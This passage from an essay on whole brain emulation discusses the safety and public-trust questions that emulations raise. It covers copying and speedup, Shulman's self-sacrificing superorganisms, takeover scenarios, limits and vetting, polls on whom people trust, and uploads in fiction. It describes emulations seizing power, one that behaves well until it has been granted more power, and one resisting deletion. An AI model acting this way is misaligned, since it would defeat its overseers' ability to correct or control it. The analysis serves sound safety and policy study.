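Real output could fall well short of 100,000 person-years. Deliveries, laboratory cultures and court hearings would take as long as ever, so the copies would gain most in work done entirely on computers, such as writing software or looking for weaknesses in other people's software. A thousand copies of one engineer would also tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes. On the other hand, Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that owners could save an emulation's state when she was most alert, then start a fresh copy from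 that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour or so.

People who call an emulation just another human are mainly describing her character, but copying and speedup change what she can do without changing her character. Eth's reassurance that no human-level mind has yet taken over the world depends on those minds being roughly equal and needing one another's help. Someone who wants to seize power today must persuade thousands of people to go along, and some of them will refuse or talk to journalists. A thousand copies of one ambitious person might include nobody who would do either. The same uniformity could also protect people, since the copies would probably all refuse an order that disgusted the original, but an owner who expected that could copy someone else.

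Governments already supervise companies with 100,000 employees. Those employees work at the government's own pace, though, and they don't share one person's loyalties.

Some supporters of emulation think these fears are exaggerated. Wong (2024) makes this case in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, written for Carboncopies, an organisation that wants to make emulations. He argues that a hundred clones of someone who doesn't understand calculus still wouldn't understand it, and that running millions of copies would be expensive. He also doubts that anyone could stay angry enough to spend centuries plotting against humanity, and thinks anyone who did would give themselves away by buying suspicious amounts of hardware and using extraordinary amounts of power.

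Wong is right that copying doesn't immediately make anybody cleverer. But at a speedup of 100, each copy could complete a four-year degree in a different subject in about 15 days. Groups also tend to beat individuals of similar average intelligence at intellectual tasks, according to AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, although most such groups contain people who differ more than copies would. Boredom is a weak safeguard if an owner can keep replacing tired copies with fresh ones. Wong's best point is about power use. He makes an exception for the few very large data centres, which he says are constantly monitored, but early emulations would probably run in such centres. Whoever monitored them would have to know which programs were running as well as how much electricity they used.

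### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman's main worry is what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members would each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Most people would resist being deleted after an hour's work, and a copy who resisted might try to escape, so a copy who accepted deletion would be far more profitable. Owners could also try different teaching methods, or simulated drugs and surgery, on thousands or millions of copies, keep the few that performed best and delete the rest.

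Shulman suggests that some people would accept deletion because they would see it as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before, provided that a recent copy carried on. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts dying for her country. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. Superorganisms could appear even if such views were rare, because an owner has to find only one capable person who holds them and can then make as many copies of her as the hardware allows.

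In Shulman's account, competing owners would keep adding copies until an emulation's wages fell to the cost of the computer she ran on. Then even a small productivity advantage would let one group outbid the others for hardware, and emulations who cared mainly about their own survival could no longer afford to run.

Copies don't automatically agree with one another. At a speedup of 100, two copies who spend a month apart each gain more than eight years of separate experience, which is easily long enough for friends to become rivals. Shulman answers that members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before their values could drift, so every working copy would have been made recently from the same saved state. Testers could examine that state exhaustively and know what all the copies wanted. The theory therefore depends on frequent resets, which would be hard to use in a group whose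 members needed to learn from long experience. Shulman calls his paper a very brief sketch, and nobody can test the theory by experiment.

If he is right, a government could staff its whole army, police force and civil service with copies of one saved state, and even assign a copy to watch every other resident. Shulman says such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. He also imagines two countries that could each destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of their own population in retaliation. Ordinary people would hold back because each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would lose 90% of its copies but could replace them on captured hardware, so the threat of retaliation would barely deter it.

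This undermines the most important part of the safety case, the claim that inherited human motives would make emulations predictable. Humans are predictable partly because nearly all of them fear death.

### Limits on copies and speed

One safeguard is to limit the number of copies an owner may run, or their speed. The table shows each limit applied to the same example.

| Rule | Work done in a calendar year | Thinking time per copy during one day's delay |
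|---|---|---|
| No limit (1,000 copies, speedup of 100) | 100,000 person-years | 100 days |
| Ordinary speed only, 1,000 copies | 1,000 person-years | 1 day |
| One copy only, speedup of 100 | 100 person-years | 100 days |
| One copy at ordinary speed | 1 person-year | 1 day |

A speed limit gives the regulator time to react. If only copying is limited, a single emulation can still think for 100 days before the regulator answers. An emulation would have roughly the abilities of one more human only if both limits applied, and it would then be of little use to people who want emulations to make AI safe. At ordinary speed, Salamon's project with a four-year lead would have four years of thinking time instead of 4,000. Governments could exempt licensed safety projects from the limits, but the public would then have to trust the groups that looked most dangerous.

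A limit on copies would also be hard to enforce. A saved emulation is a file that uses no processing power until someone runs it, so an owner could declare one copy and keep a thousand in storage. Inspectors could more easily limit an owner's total computing power. The same hardware could run roughly 1,000 copies at ordinary speed or ten at 100 times that speed, so this would limit the total amount of work but let the owner choose between more copies and faster ones.

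Shulman doubts that human officials could enforce limits without emulated police, who might themselves have to be a superorganism to keep their loyalties stable. He also expects countries to undercut one another by loosening their limits. An emulation economy might double in size every few weeks, and doubling monthly would make it 64 times as large in six months. A country that kept strict limits while its rival dropped them would soon be at the rival's mercy.

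He does suggest a solution, which again relies on copies. Two governments that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams with emulations from both sides. Each member could raise the alarm independently, and all messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Resetting the inspectors regularly would stop them from carrying military secrets home. This might well work between governments that already had loyal emulations, but it would be a strange thing to offer voters who were already nervous about copies, because they would have to feel safer with copies everywhere.

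### How people react to being copied

The little evidence available suggests that most people dislike the idea of being a copy. Only 28% of Thornton and colleagues' participants would accept surviving as one, and being "just a copy or clone" tied for third among their worries. Most thought life as an upload would be a new chapter rather than a direct continuation of their previous selves.

Thornton and colleagues asked about copies just after participants had watched a clip from *Soma*, which may have encouraged these answers. In the clip, Simon feels that he is only a copy, left behind while the "original" Simon goes into space, and he says that the copies are "not us". People who had watched a cheerful story about copies might have minded less. The question was also about surviving as a copy, so the answers don't show how people would feel about a thousand copies.

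Other researchers have studied AI clones, machine-learning systems that imitate a living person using that person's data. They are closer to the diary-trained language model than to an emulation, but they already exist in simple forms, so people can picture them. UBC Computer Science's *AI cloning* (2023) describes work by Lee, Ma, Kim and Yoon on how people feel about having AI clones of themselves. According to UBC Magazine's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*, the team presented eight imagined scenarios to 20 people of varied ages and backgrounds.

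Participants feared both the clone itself and what others might do with it. They worried that it could exploit their identity and take their place, which the researchers named "doppelgänger-phobia". They also worried about losing part of what made them unique and about meeting a clone of somebody they knew. The study had 20 participants, so it can show what kinds of fear exist but not how common they are. Its scenarios were also written to explore risks, which would naturally bring risks to mind.

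Later papers on digital doubles raise similar problems but don't measure how the public sees them. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a paper on chatbots that imitate their users for mental health support, warns that an intruder could exploit a user's identity through her clone, and that adolescents might have trouble separating their own identity from the clone's influence. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025) discusses companies that profit from a person's likeness and developers who clone people without their explicit permission.

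An emulation could make all of these fears worse. A chatbot trained on someone's messages can embarrass her or deceive her bank, but an emulation could take her place. Still, some people might mind an accurate copy less than a crude one, because an accurate copy would share their scruples about misusing their name.

### Other people's copies

These studies are mainly about people's fear of being copied themselves, which involves worries about identity, consent and theft. Fear of other people's copies is about safety, and the arguments about superorganisms give reasons for it. Someone might happily copy herself to finish her work early and still dread a thousand copies of her rival, while another person might find being copied unbearable but feel safe living among other people's copies. Answers about being copied are therefore poor evidence of how safe people think emulations are.

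People with either fear could still support the same policy. A law requiring a person's consent for every copy would mainly protect the person copied, but it would also slow down anyone who wanted an army of copies, unless the people being copied were willing. Voters who cared only about protecting their own identity might support strict limits on copying, so safety campaigners could gain allies without persuading anybody that superorganisms are likely.

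The closest thing to a study of how people react to copies of others used photographs. In research described in Cybered's *New robots may be creepier*, participants rated the eeriness of images showing several people with the same face, several people with different faces, or one person. Identical faces looked eerier than different ones. The effect was stronger with four identical faces than with two, so people may well react worse to larger groups of copies.

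Finding people eerie is different from thinking they are dangerous, and the viewers knew nothing about what the people in the photographs wanted. Almost nobody has seen several strangers with the same face, and the eeriness might fade once the sight became ordinary. The emulations' owner could also give each copy a different appearance and voice, which would probably make customers more comfortable. But this would hide that a thousand apparently separate advisers were copies of one person, so a rule requiring copies to be labelled might make emulations safer while making them look more frightening.

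### Does a very fast mind seem like a mind?

People tend to see the most mind in things that move at about human speed. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, first asked 240 students and passers-by to rate how fast various animals, plants and a rock moved, and how much of a mind each appeared to have. In all three groups, the further something was from human speed, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63. The animals' brain sizes did not explain the pattern.

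That result could reflect other things people know about sloths and hummingbirds, so the researchers ran three experiments that changed only the speed or the surroundings. Each effect size in the table is on a scale from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation in mind ratings that a peak at human speed accounts for.

| What participants watched | Participants | The fast version | Effect size |
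|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, action figures and an animation | 63 | 2.5 to 8 times the human-like speed | 0.13 |
| Pedestrians on a city street | 49 | About 1.5 times normal walking speed | 0.30 |
| An animated purple blob eating a car | 94 | About 3 times as fast as the people behind it | 0.04 |

The blob moved at the same speed in every film, and only the pace of the people in the background changed. The blob still seemed to viewers to have more mind when the people matched its pace, but the effect was small and only borderline statistically significant. If the effect is real, people judge speed against the humans nearby. In the experiment with robots and figures, the fastest ones received the lowest ratings for mind. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that participants took them for automatic machines that could not think.

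If speed had the same effect on emulations, a sped-up emulation would seem less like a person, and people would find it harder to believe that she had a conscience. But people who gave her low mind ratings would not necessarily fear her, because they might regard her as a harmless piece of equipment.

Later work makes the fearful interpretation more plausible. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, noticed that the earlier ratings had covered mostly desirable qualities, such as intelligence, so they showed the pedestrian films to 96 students and asked about unpleasant qualities too. Scheming takes thought, so if people saw less mind in fast walkers, they should also have found them less capable of scheming. Instead, the students rated fast walkers as more scheming, at 4.47 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.92 for people walking at an average speed. They also rated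 fast walkers as less helpful (3.76 compared with 4.76) but equally smart (4.75 for both).

A mind that seems clever, unhelpful and a little devious is close to what people fear in an advanced AI. Hernandez and colleagues think that unusual speed makes people like someone less, and that this dislike spreads to their other judgements of that person. General feelings about the walker accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and bad qualities, but only 22% of the link with good ones. Part of the effect may also be sensible judgement, since someone who hurries past other pedestrians probably is less likely to stop and help.

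The two papers might apply to different audiences. Hernandez and colleagues tested only human walkers and say that their explanation may not cover animals or machines. People might find an emulation's speed sinister if they saw her as a person, but take it as proof that she had no mind if they saw her as a machine.

Neither paper gives much evidence about a speedup of 100. The fastest film ran at eight times the human-like speed, and the fast walkers moved only about 50% faster than everyone else. Most of the participants were students, and none rated how dangerous anything was. The biggest difference is that all of them watched something move, whereas thinking is invisible, and people often admire quick thinkers. Chatbots already write a page in seconds, and their users can judge them without seeing anything move quickly.

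An emulation would also have to slow down to hold a conversation. Her owner could pause her between sentences, or let her think for 100 minutes about each minute of a customer's talk and then answer at a normal pace. On a screen she would look like any other caller, so the cues in these experiments would be missing, and people would learn about her speed mainly from its results. If a company's emulations found every loophole in a government's new safety rules overnight, the public might find that far more alarming than a fast walker, but no experiment has tested this.

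## Whose mind would be copied, and would the public trust that person?

Safety researchers try to find out what goals a machine-learning AI has, but with an emulation they would start by asking whose mind was copied. Two companies could use the same scanner, software and computers, and one could produce a safe emulation and the other a dangerous one only because they had copied different people.

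Whether someone would feel safe around emulations could therefore reasonably depend on whose minds were copied. Recent polls measure how much people trust executives, scientists, officials and strangers as they are today. The respondents were not thinking about emulation, so their answers suggest only which candidates for copying would start with some goodwill.

A candidate's past is also weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems, because most people have never held power that nobody could check. Founders and politicians have held some power, so their records are better evidence, but many of them sought that power, which may be a reason to trust them less.

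### One ill-intentioned upload

In March 2019 Carboncopies held a workshop on emulation and AI safety, which Wiley (2019) summarises in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. Randal Koene, the organisation's founder, asked whether emulation would reduce the danger from AI or add to it. He suggested it might add to the danger if a solitary bad actor were uploaded and became "a hegemonic god, of sorts".

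An upload with bad character would also need control of her own hardware (or an owner who shared her aims), a lead over everyone who might resist, and some way of turning fast thinking into money, access or followers to get that far. A spiteful clerk emulated at ordinary speed on a company's locked server would have none of these. The first upload of a powerful person might have all three, because no other emulation would exist to notice what she was doing. The hundredth upload would have ninety-nine possible opponents, so the choice of person matters most for the first uploads.

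A bad actor could also use machine-learning AI to seize power, but he would have to rely on a system whose motives he could not check. He would not have that problem if he were emulated and became the powerful system himself. In this respect, a reliable copy of human motives is worse than an unreliable machine, which might not do what he wants.

Choosing a decent person might not be enough either. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, suggested at the workshop that there could be highly capable emulations that aren't quite human, and asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some advantage. A conscientious person could become the bad actor Koene described by making one useful change to herself after another.

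The public should understand the fear of a malicious upload, since a Quinnipiac University poll found more people worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone. But in Thornton and colleagues' study, participants ranked this fear below abuse of the upload, giving 38 points to the preservation of corrupt or evil minds and 95 to abuse. In a separate ranking of benefits, "preserving brilliant minds" scored 59. Participants gave out a similar number of points in each ranking, so brilliant uploads seem to have attracted them slightly more than evil ones worried them, though they may not have considered that one mind could be both brilliant and evil.

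### Which candidates would people trust?

The best single comparison of possible candidates is Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), a November 2025 telephone survey that asked 1,022 adults in Britain which types of people they generally trusted to tell the truth. Ipsos' *Global Trustworthiness Index 2024* (2024) asked 23,530 adults in 32 countries to rate each group's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. The last column below is the percentage who found a group trustworthy minus the percentage who found it untrustworthy.

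| Possible candidates | Britain: trusted to tell the truth | 32 countries: net trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 85% | +43 |
| Scientists | 81% | +41 |
| Ordinary people | 61% | +20 |
| Civil servants | 52% | −4 |
| Business leaders | 31% | −5 |
| Government ministers | 14% | −30 |
| Politicians generally | 9% | −43 |

The order is the same in both surveys. If people were copied first because of their wealth or office, most early emulations would come from the groups in the bottom three rows.

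An honest person can still be ruthless with power, so motives matter too, and the public rates scientists' motives slightly less favorably than their honesty. Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* reports that 70% of 5,281 UK adults surveyed in 2025 agreed that scientists want to make life better for the average person, down from 82% six years earlier. Scientists would still start with far more public trust than any politician.

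Political differences complicate the choice of whose mind to copy. According to Ipsos, supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, trust most professions less than other people do, but they trust the ordinary person more. Among Reform supporters, 70% trusted the ordinary person and 68% trusted scientists, compared with 59% and 93% of Labour supporters. In all four parties that Ipsos analysed, a majority of supporters trusted scientists and a majority trusted the ordinary person, but only 30% of Reform supporters trusted civil servants. Baby boomers were also more likely than adults under 30 to trust the ordinary person (68% versus 46%).

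#### Company founders

Founders of AI companies are obvious early candidates to be copied because they could pay for the technology and might own it. Americans who have an opinion of them tend to view them unfavourably. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 18% of 2,000 adults viewed OpenAI's chief executive favourably in April 2026, 28% viewed him unfavourably, and 31% were not familiar with him. In a June 2025 poll published by Tech Oversight (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 14% viewed him favourably and 50% unfavourably. Much of that difference is probably because Verasight let people answer that their view was neither favourable nor unfavourable.

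Being better known doesn't seem to help much. In another Tech Oversight poll (2026), about a third of respondents viewed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favourably and 49% unfavourably. Young people's trust in technology executives was also low in a 2026 poll covered by TechSpot. Altman ranked second, trusted by only 31%, followed by Elon Musk with 30% and Zuckerberg with 29%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had 24%.

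Public trust in a company can differ from trust in its head. Anthropic ranked 15th out of 100 well-known brands for reputation in a survey reported by Axios (2026), despite Amodei's low score among young people. Many of them may not know who he is. Politics can also affect a company's reputation. In the same survey, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

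An emulation of an AI company's founder would come from an industry that most people already think careless. Trust in AI companies was low even before the events of 2026. The Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS supplement found that 23% of US adults trusted AI companies to put safety over profits and 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of it. These figures are only a baseline, since no later poll has used the same wording. In September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times.

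People in other countries might be less suspicious. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes distrust of AI brands as almost entirely confined to the English-speaking developed world, with high net trust in Africa, South America and Asia. Trusting an AI brand is very different from wanting its chief executive to live indefinitely as an emulation, but a founder whom Americans would reject might be more acceptable to Nigerians.

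#### Politicians and officials

In November 2026, just after the midterm elections, Pew Research Center surveyed 10,247 adults about seven national politicians for *How Americans View Trump, Key Administration Officials and Democratic Congressional Leaders* (2026). More respondents viewed each politician unfavourably than favourably. The figures were 64% unfavourable and 34% favourable for Donald Trump, and 49% and 22% for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

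Partisan division is a worse problem, and the averages don't show it. Among Republicans, 67% viewed Trump favourably, compared with 7% of Democrats. Familiar human motives reassure only people who like the person, so an emulation of almost any leading politician would reassure one part of the country and alarm another, though both would be reacting to the same well-documented character.

A little-known civil servant would cause less of an uproar, though perhaps only until journalists found out how she voted.

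### Would people rather have a human in charge?

Supporters of emulation could reply that even an unpopular human is better than a machine. Polls seem at first to support this. Most Americans would refuse an AI boss, including 82% of the youngest adults, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents wanted AI kept under human control.

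But "human control" doesn't specify which humans would be in control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report from the same AP-NORC poll that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Many respondents must have wanted humans to control AI while disapproving of how Trump, who had most of that control, was handling it.

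An Irish survey gives a more direct comparison because it asked about AI alongside groups of people. Adworld's *Influencers, Politicians and AI Rank Lowest in Ipsos B&A Trust Index* reports that 29% trusted AI to tell the truth in 2025, compared with 32% for government ministers, 23% for politicians and 7% for social media influencers. Respondents may have been judging AI on factual accuracy and ministers on honesty. Even so, the result suggests that being human doesn't earn trust by itself. At first, the public might trust an emulated nurse far more than AI, but an emulated politician only as much as AI or less.

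Because these are polls rather than experiments, they can't isolate what people dislike about a machine in charge. Someone who refuses an AI boss may be objecting to its lack of feeling or to the company that would own it. An emulation might have feelings but still belong to such a company. Views on an AI boss may also differ from views on being governed by an AI, because an employee can resign.

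An experiment could separate these reasons by describing one powerful job, such as deciding who gets scarce medical treatment, and randomly telling participants that a living person, her emulation or a trained AI held it. Researchers would also need to vary the person. If people preferred a scientist's emulation to the AI but preferred the AI to a billionaire's emulation, then whose mind was copied would matter more to them than whether the mind was human. Without the emulation condition, the experiment would show how people feel about a living person and an AI, but not which of the two they would see an emulation as closer to.

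### Rulers and billionaires who never die

Death limits the power of people whom nobody can remove. A dictator's opponents can wait for him to grow old, and a great fortune usually passes to heirs who quarrel over it or spend it. An emulation would not age, and if its owner kept backups, it might survive even if a data centre were destroyed. A $1 billion fortune that grew by 3% a year after inflation would be worth about $19 billion after a century, and the person who made it would still control it.

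In September 2025, an open microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of humans living to 150. The exchange suggests that some rulers are interested in living much longer, which makes the worry about undying rulers harder to dismiss as science fiction. But they were not discussing uploads, and the exchange is not evidence of public opinion.

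Direct evidence of how the public feels is limited. In Thornton and colleagues' ranking, access only for the rich and powerful scored 49 points, about half as many as abuse. Some participants who chose it may have feared that billionaires would become immortal, while others may just have thought it unfair that they couldn't afford uploading themselves. Cheaper uploading would satisfy the second group but do little for the first, because billionaires could still upload.

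The study's questions about immortality were about the participants' own lives. More than a third preferred living forever to extending their lives by a fixed amount, mostly because they feared death or loved life. A person can want immortality for herself and her family and still be glad that tyrants die.

Tallinn complained at the Carboncopies workshop that powerful decision-makers concentrate on short-term risks and goals. A leader who expected to be around in 300 years would have a selfish reason to care about slow dangers such as climate change. But the same leader could also persist in a mistake for 300 years, and voters who tolerate a bad president because the term is only four years would no longer have that reassurance.

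### Ways of choosing whom to emulate

#### Vetting

Governments could prohibit running an emulation of anyone who had not passed a character examination. Current methods scan the brain after death, so examiners could review the person's whole life, including how she behaved when she was ill, old or no longer needed anyone's good opinion. A healthy candidate who asked to die early in order to be uploaded would deserve closer scrutiny.

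Examiners could then test the emulation itself by giving it chances to abuse power in a simulation. This would fill the largest gap in an ordinary person's record, which is how they behave when they have power. Examiners could restart the emulation from the same saved state before each test so that it couldn't learn which offers were tests. A clever candidate might still suspect, even on her first day as an emulation, that any sudden offer of power was a test.

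Vetting would have to be very good to keep dangerous people out. Suppose 1% of applicants would abuse great power, and examiners reject 90% of them along with 10% of the decent applicants. About one in 900 of those who pass would still be dangerous. If ambitious people were keener to apply, so that 10% of applicants were dangerous, about one in 80 of those who pass would be. This is plausible because manipulative people approve of uploading slightly more than others do.

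People would also want to know who the examiners were. In Britain, 85% of people trust doctors to tell the truth and 78% trust judges, so the public would be much more likely to accept a panel of doctors and judges than one that reported to a minister.

#### Many different volunteers

At the workshop, AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a small group of wise people or the general public should oversee the world's AIs. He thought a small group was already in charge, but that it consisted of corporate and military leaders who had taken control, not people chosen for their wisdom. He preferred democratic oversight. Wiley disagreed, arguing that crowds turn into mobs and that a majority might use its control against minorities.

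Their argument was about control of AI, but it applies just as well to emulations. Copying many different people would avoid relying on one person's character, and choosing them by lottery, as jurors are chosen, would keep out people who campaigned for the job. A lottery would also suit the respondents who trust the ordinary person more than any official.

Whether larger numbers make people safer depends on how much one bad upload could do, the question Koene raises. With the one-in-900 risk above, the chance of including at least one dangerous upload is about 11% in a group of 100 and about 67% in a group of 1,000. Each new volunteer adds to the danger if a single bad upload can dominate everyone, but makes the group safer if the others can stop her by outnumbering her. A government that chose this remedy would therefore have to start the volunteers together on equal hardware and make sure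 none could secretly get more.

#### Public ownership

Public ownership would answer the complaint that only the rich and powerful could upload themselves, and it would take emulations away from companies that most Americans distrust. But governments would then own them, and people may not trust governments either. When Tech Oversight's 2025 poll asked whom people trusted most to decide policy on technologies such as AI, only 24% chose the federal government over state governments and technology executives. In Britain, people might see state ownership as ownership by ministers, whom 14% trust to tell the truth.

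People seem happier with government as a regulator. Most respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards for AI. People might accept an independent public trust more readily than a ministry, particularly if judges could overrule its decisions. Even among Reform UK supporters, 60% trust judges.

#### Authority that others can take back

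Voters routinely give power to people they only half trust, because they can remove them later. An emulation could likewise hold office for a fixed term, with limited computing power. Several institutions would each have the right to suspend it, so that no single minister or company could make it obey by threatening to suspend it. This looks like the most promising remedy, because the public wouldn't have to agree on whose character is good enough.

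Gradual promotion works only if the overseers can act before the emulation does, so the emulation would need a speed limit, at least while the overseers are human. The overseers would also have to decide how much power to grant at the start. Anders Sandberg said at the workshop that the worst kind of AI would work reasonably well until some turning point, then become dangerous when it was too late to avoid the harm. He wanted to encounter the risks early, while the systems were still manageable. An ambitious emulation that understood people well could behave perfectly through years of small responsibilities, so gradual promotion would catch impulsive or careless emulations more reliably than patient ones.

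People would also have to be willing to carry out a removal. Many would hesitate to delete an emulation they had come to see as a person, and she would have strong reason to resist. If she could instead retire and run at ordinary speed, with no powers and a guarantee that nobody would switch her off, she would have less reason to resist and the overseers would find it easier to vote her out.

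## Does fiction teach people to fear uploads?

People judging an emulation would draw partly on films, television and games. Writers have imagined uploads since the 1950s. Thornton and colleagues note that many people trace the idea to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars*, in which a computer stores people's minds at the end of their lives and can later load them into artificial bodies.

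In the surveys on this question, science-fiction fans approve of uploading more than other people do, the opposite of what we would expect if stories like this taught people to fear uploads. That doesn't prove the stories are harmless, because fans choose what they watch. No known experiment has tested whether a story about uploads makes people feel less safe around them.

In fiction, some uploads threaten people, some are victims, and others have simply escaped death. The works described here illustrate these roles but don't show which is most common, and nobody appears to have counted.

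### Uploads as threats

In the film *Transcendence* (2014), anti-technology extremists fatally poison an AI researcher, Will Caster, and his wife Evelyn uploads him before he dies. Once she connects him to the internet, he makes a fortune on the financial markets and builds a huge data centre under a desert town. He invents microscopic machines that heal sick people but also let him control their bodies. Will's rise is close to what safety researchers fear, because he turns fast thinking into money, hardware and followers before anyone can stop him.

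The ending makes the film's warning less clear. Will seems to have been trying to heal the planet, as Evelyn had always wanted, and the computer virus that destroys him also shuts down the internet and electricity around the world. Viewers could leave the cinema afraid of uploads or regretting that the characters had been so afraid of one.

The animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023) includes uploads with very different characters. A technology company scans a dying engineer, David Kim, tells his family that the procedure failed and secretly puts his upload to work. Kidnappers upload another engineer, Chanda, against his will, and he breaks free and takes revenge. The uploads can act far faster than people, although a flaw makes them deteriorate as they run. Chanda's speed makes him dangerous, but he attacks out of ordinary human resentment, which the scan copied.

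### Uploads as victims

"White Christmas", a 2014 episode of *Black Mirror*, treats speedup as something an owner can do to an upload. A woman pays for a digital copy of her own mind to run her house. The copy believes she is the original and refuses to work, so a technician speeds her up, making her spend weeks alone with nothing to do while only moments pass for him, until she gives in. At the end of the episode, the police leave the copy of a murder suspect running over Christmas at 1,000 years a minute, a speedup of more than 500 million. Speedup gives these uploads no power because someone else controls how fast they run, whereas the safety debate usually treats it as a source of power.

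The horror in the video game *Soma* comes mainly from copying. Simon has a brain scan after a car crash in 2015 and wakes up in 2104 in an underwater station, the only place on Earth to survive a meteor impact. He and Catherine, an uploaded computer scientist, try to launch the last stored brain scans into space. Simon expects to move from one body to the next, but the equipment can only copy him, leaving the earlier Simon behind.

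The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain scan that anyone could run. Miguel Acevedo volunteers for the scan but later loses control of the file, and other people run vast numbers of copies as cheap labour. The article explains in a flat, technical tone how to keep the copies cooperative and how long they last before they wear out. Users value this scan partly because Acevedo is so willing when he first wakes up. A government that chose a kind and obliging person for safety might therefore also be choosing the person who is easiest to exploit.

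### Uploads who have escaped death

*Black Mirror* also produced one of the warmest stories about uploading. In "San Junipero" (2016), two women fall in love in a simulated seaside town that old and dying people can visit, and both eventually choose to stay there after death. The uploads harm no one. They depend completely on the company that runs the computers, but nothing goes wrong in the story.

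The early episodes of *Upload* portray the company as less trustworthy. Nathan, a software developer, dies after a car accident and wakes up in Lakeview, a virtual resort owned by a firm called Horizon. People who can't pay for enough data, known as 2Gigs, have restricted lives and no customer service. Bhargava, in a chapter also titled *Upload*, reads the first season as a cautionary satire about selling the afterlife. In the final season, released in 2025, a rogue AI threatens Lakeview and perhaps the outside world.

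Another work from 2025, the *Black Mirror* episode "USS Callister: Into Infinity", makes one character both a threat and a victim. Digital copies of a company's employees are hiding in an online game, where they rob players to survive. At the centre of the game they find a copy of Robert Daly, a dead programmer who had tormented them in an earlier episode. The head of the company had secretly copied Daly and left the copy there to build the game's worlds. The copy seems gentle and lonely until he tries to keep a copy of the heroine as a companion against her will.

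### Who is to blame in these stories?

The table gives one reading of where the harm comes from in each work.

| Work | Main cause of harm | Mainly to blame |
|---|---|---|
| *Transcendence* | Speed and unlimited growth | The upload, or the people who attack him |
| *Pantheon* | Speed combined with anger | Companies, then some of the uploads |
| "White Christmas" | Speedup as punishment | The owner, the technician and the police |
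| *Soma* | Copying | Mostly the station's AI, which puts brain scans into machines |
| "Lena" | Mass copying of a willing worker | The people who run the copies |
| "San Junipero" | No serious harm | Nobody |
| *Upload* (early episodes) | Ownership and price | The company |
| "USS Callister: Into Infinity" | One man's character | The head of the company and the upload |

Uploads seriously endanger other people in only three of the eight works, and in *Pantheon* and "Into Infinity" an owner wrongs the upload first. Someone who learned about uploads from these stories could reasonably fear the owner rather than the upload. That would fit the common worry that people will misuse AI, and also the greater concern for uploads as victims among Thornton and colleagues' participants, though they had just watched clips from two of these works.

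*Soma* and the last season of *Upload* come closest to comparing uploads with machine AI, which pollsters have never asked the public to do. In both, a machine AI causes much of the danger and the audience follows the uploads. Their writers evidently expected people to side with a mind that used to be human, which is a sensible guess but no substitute for a poll.

### Do science-fiction fans fear uploads more?

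Science-fiction fans approved more of uploading in all four samples that Laakasuo and colleagues studied in 2018. The researchers measured interest in the genre with 12 statements, such as "I consider myself a major consumer of science fiction", which people rated from 1 to 7. With other traits held constant, each extra point of interest went with a rise in approval that ranged from 0.10 points among the Americans to 0.29 in the second group of library visitors. In that library group, two people three points apart in their interest in science fiction would differ by almost 0.9 points in approval, about the same gap as for a three-point difference in concern with purity.

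Interest in science fiction also seemed to account for much of the difference between men's and women's approval of uploading. Women in the two library groups approved of it less than men, by about half a point, but the gap was too small to distinguish from chance after the researchers adjusted for interest in science fiction. Thornton found the same link between science fiction and approval in her 2020 online survey.

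A larger survey asked 1,015 US adults in February 2024 how much they supported developing the technology to upload human minds. Average support was 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, a little below neutral. Support was 0.27 points higher for each step up a four-step scale of how often people watched science fiction, after allowing for politics, religion, age and several other traits. Overall television and film viewing had no clear link with support.

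The same survey asked regular viewers how immersed they felt in science fiction. More immersed viewers believed more strongly that people would develop uploading, but they did not support it more. If the stories had persuaded people, the most immersed viewers should have been the most supportive. This hints that viewers' tastes matter more than persuasion by the stories. The evidence is only suggestive, because people who watch a lot of science fiction also tend to get absorbed in it, which makes the effects of viewing and immersion hard to separate statistically.

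#### Why fans are a poor test

These correlations can't separate the effect of stories from the tastes of the people who seek them out. Someone who likes strange technology may enjoy science fiction and approve of uploading without either causing the other. Laakasuo and colleagues' scale makes the problem worse because it mixes exposure with liking. For example, someone who has read very little science fiction could agree with its statement that science fiction is an interesting topic.

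Surveys can also miss fear caused by fiction if frightened viewers stop watching. Suppose "White Christmas" horrified half its audience, who then avoided anything similar, while the other half went on to watch more. In a later survey, fans of such stories would be relaxed about uploading. Surveying the same people over several years could reveal this effect, but in the existing surveys each person answered only once.

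Even if stories did make fans approve of uploading, the fans might still think uploads dangerous.

#### What AIMS found about science fiction

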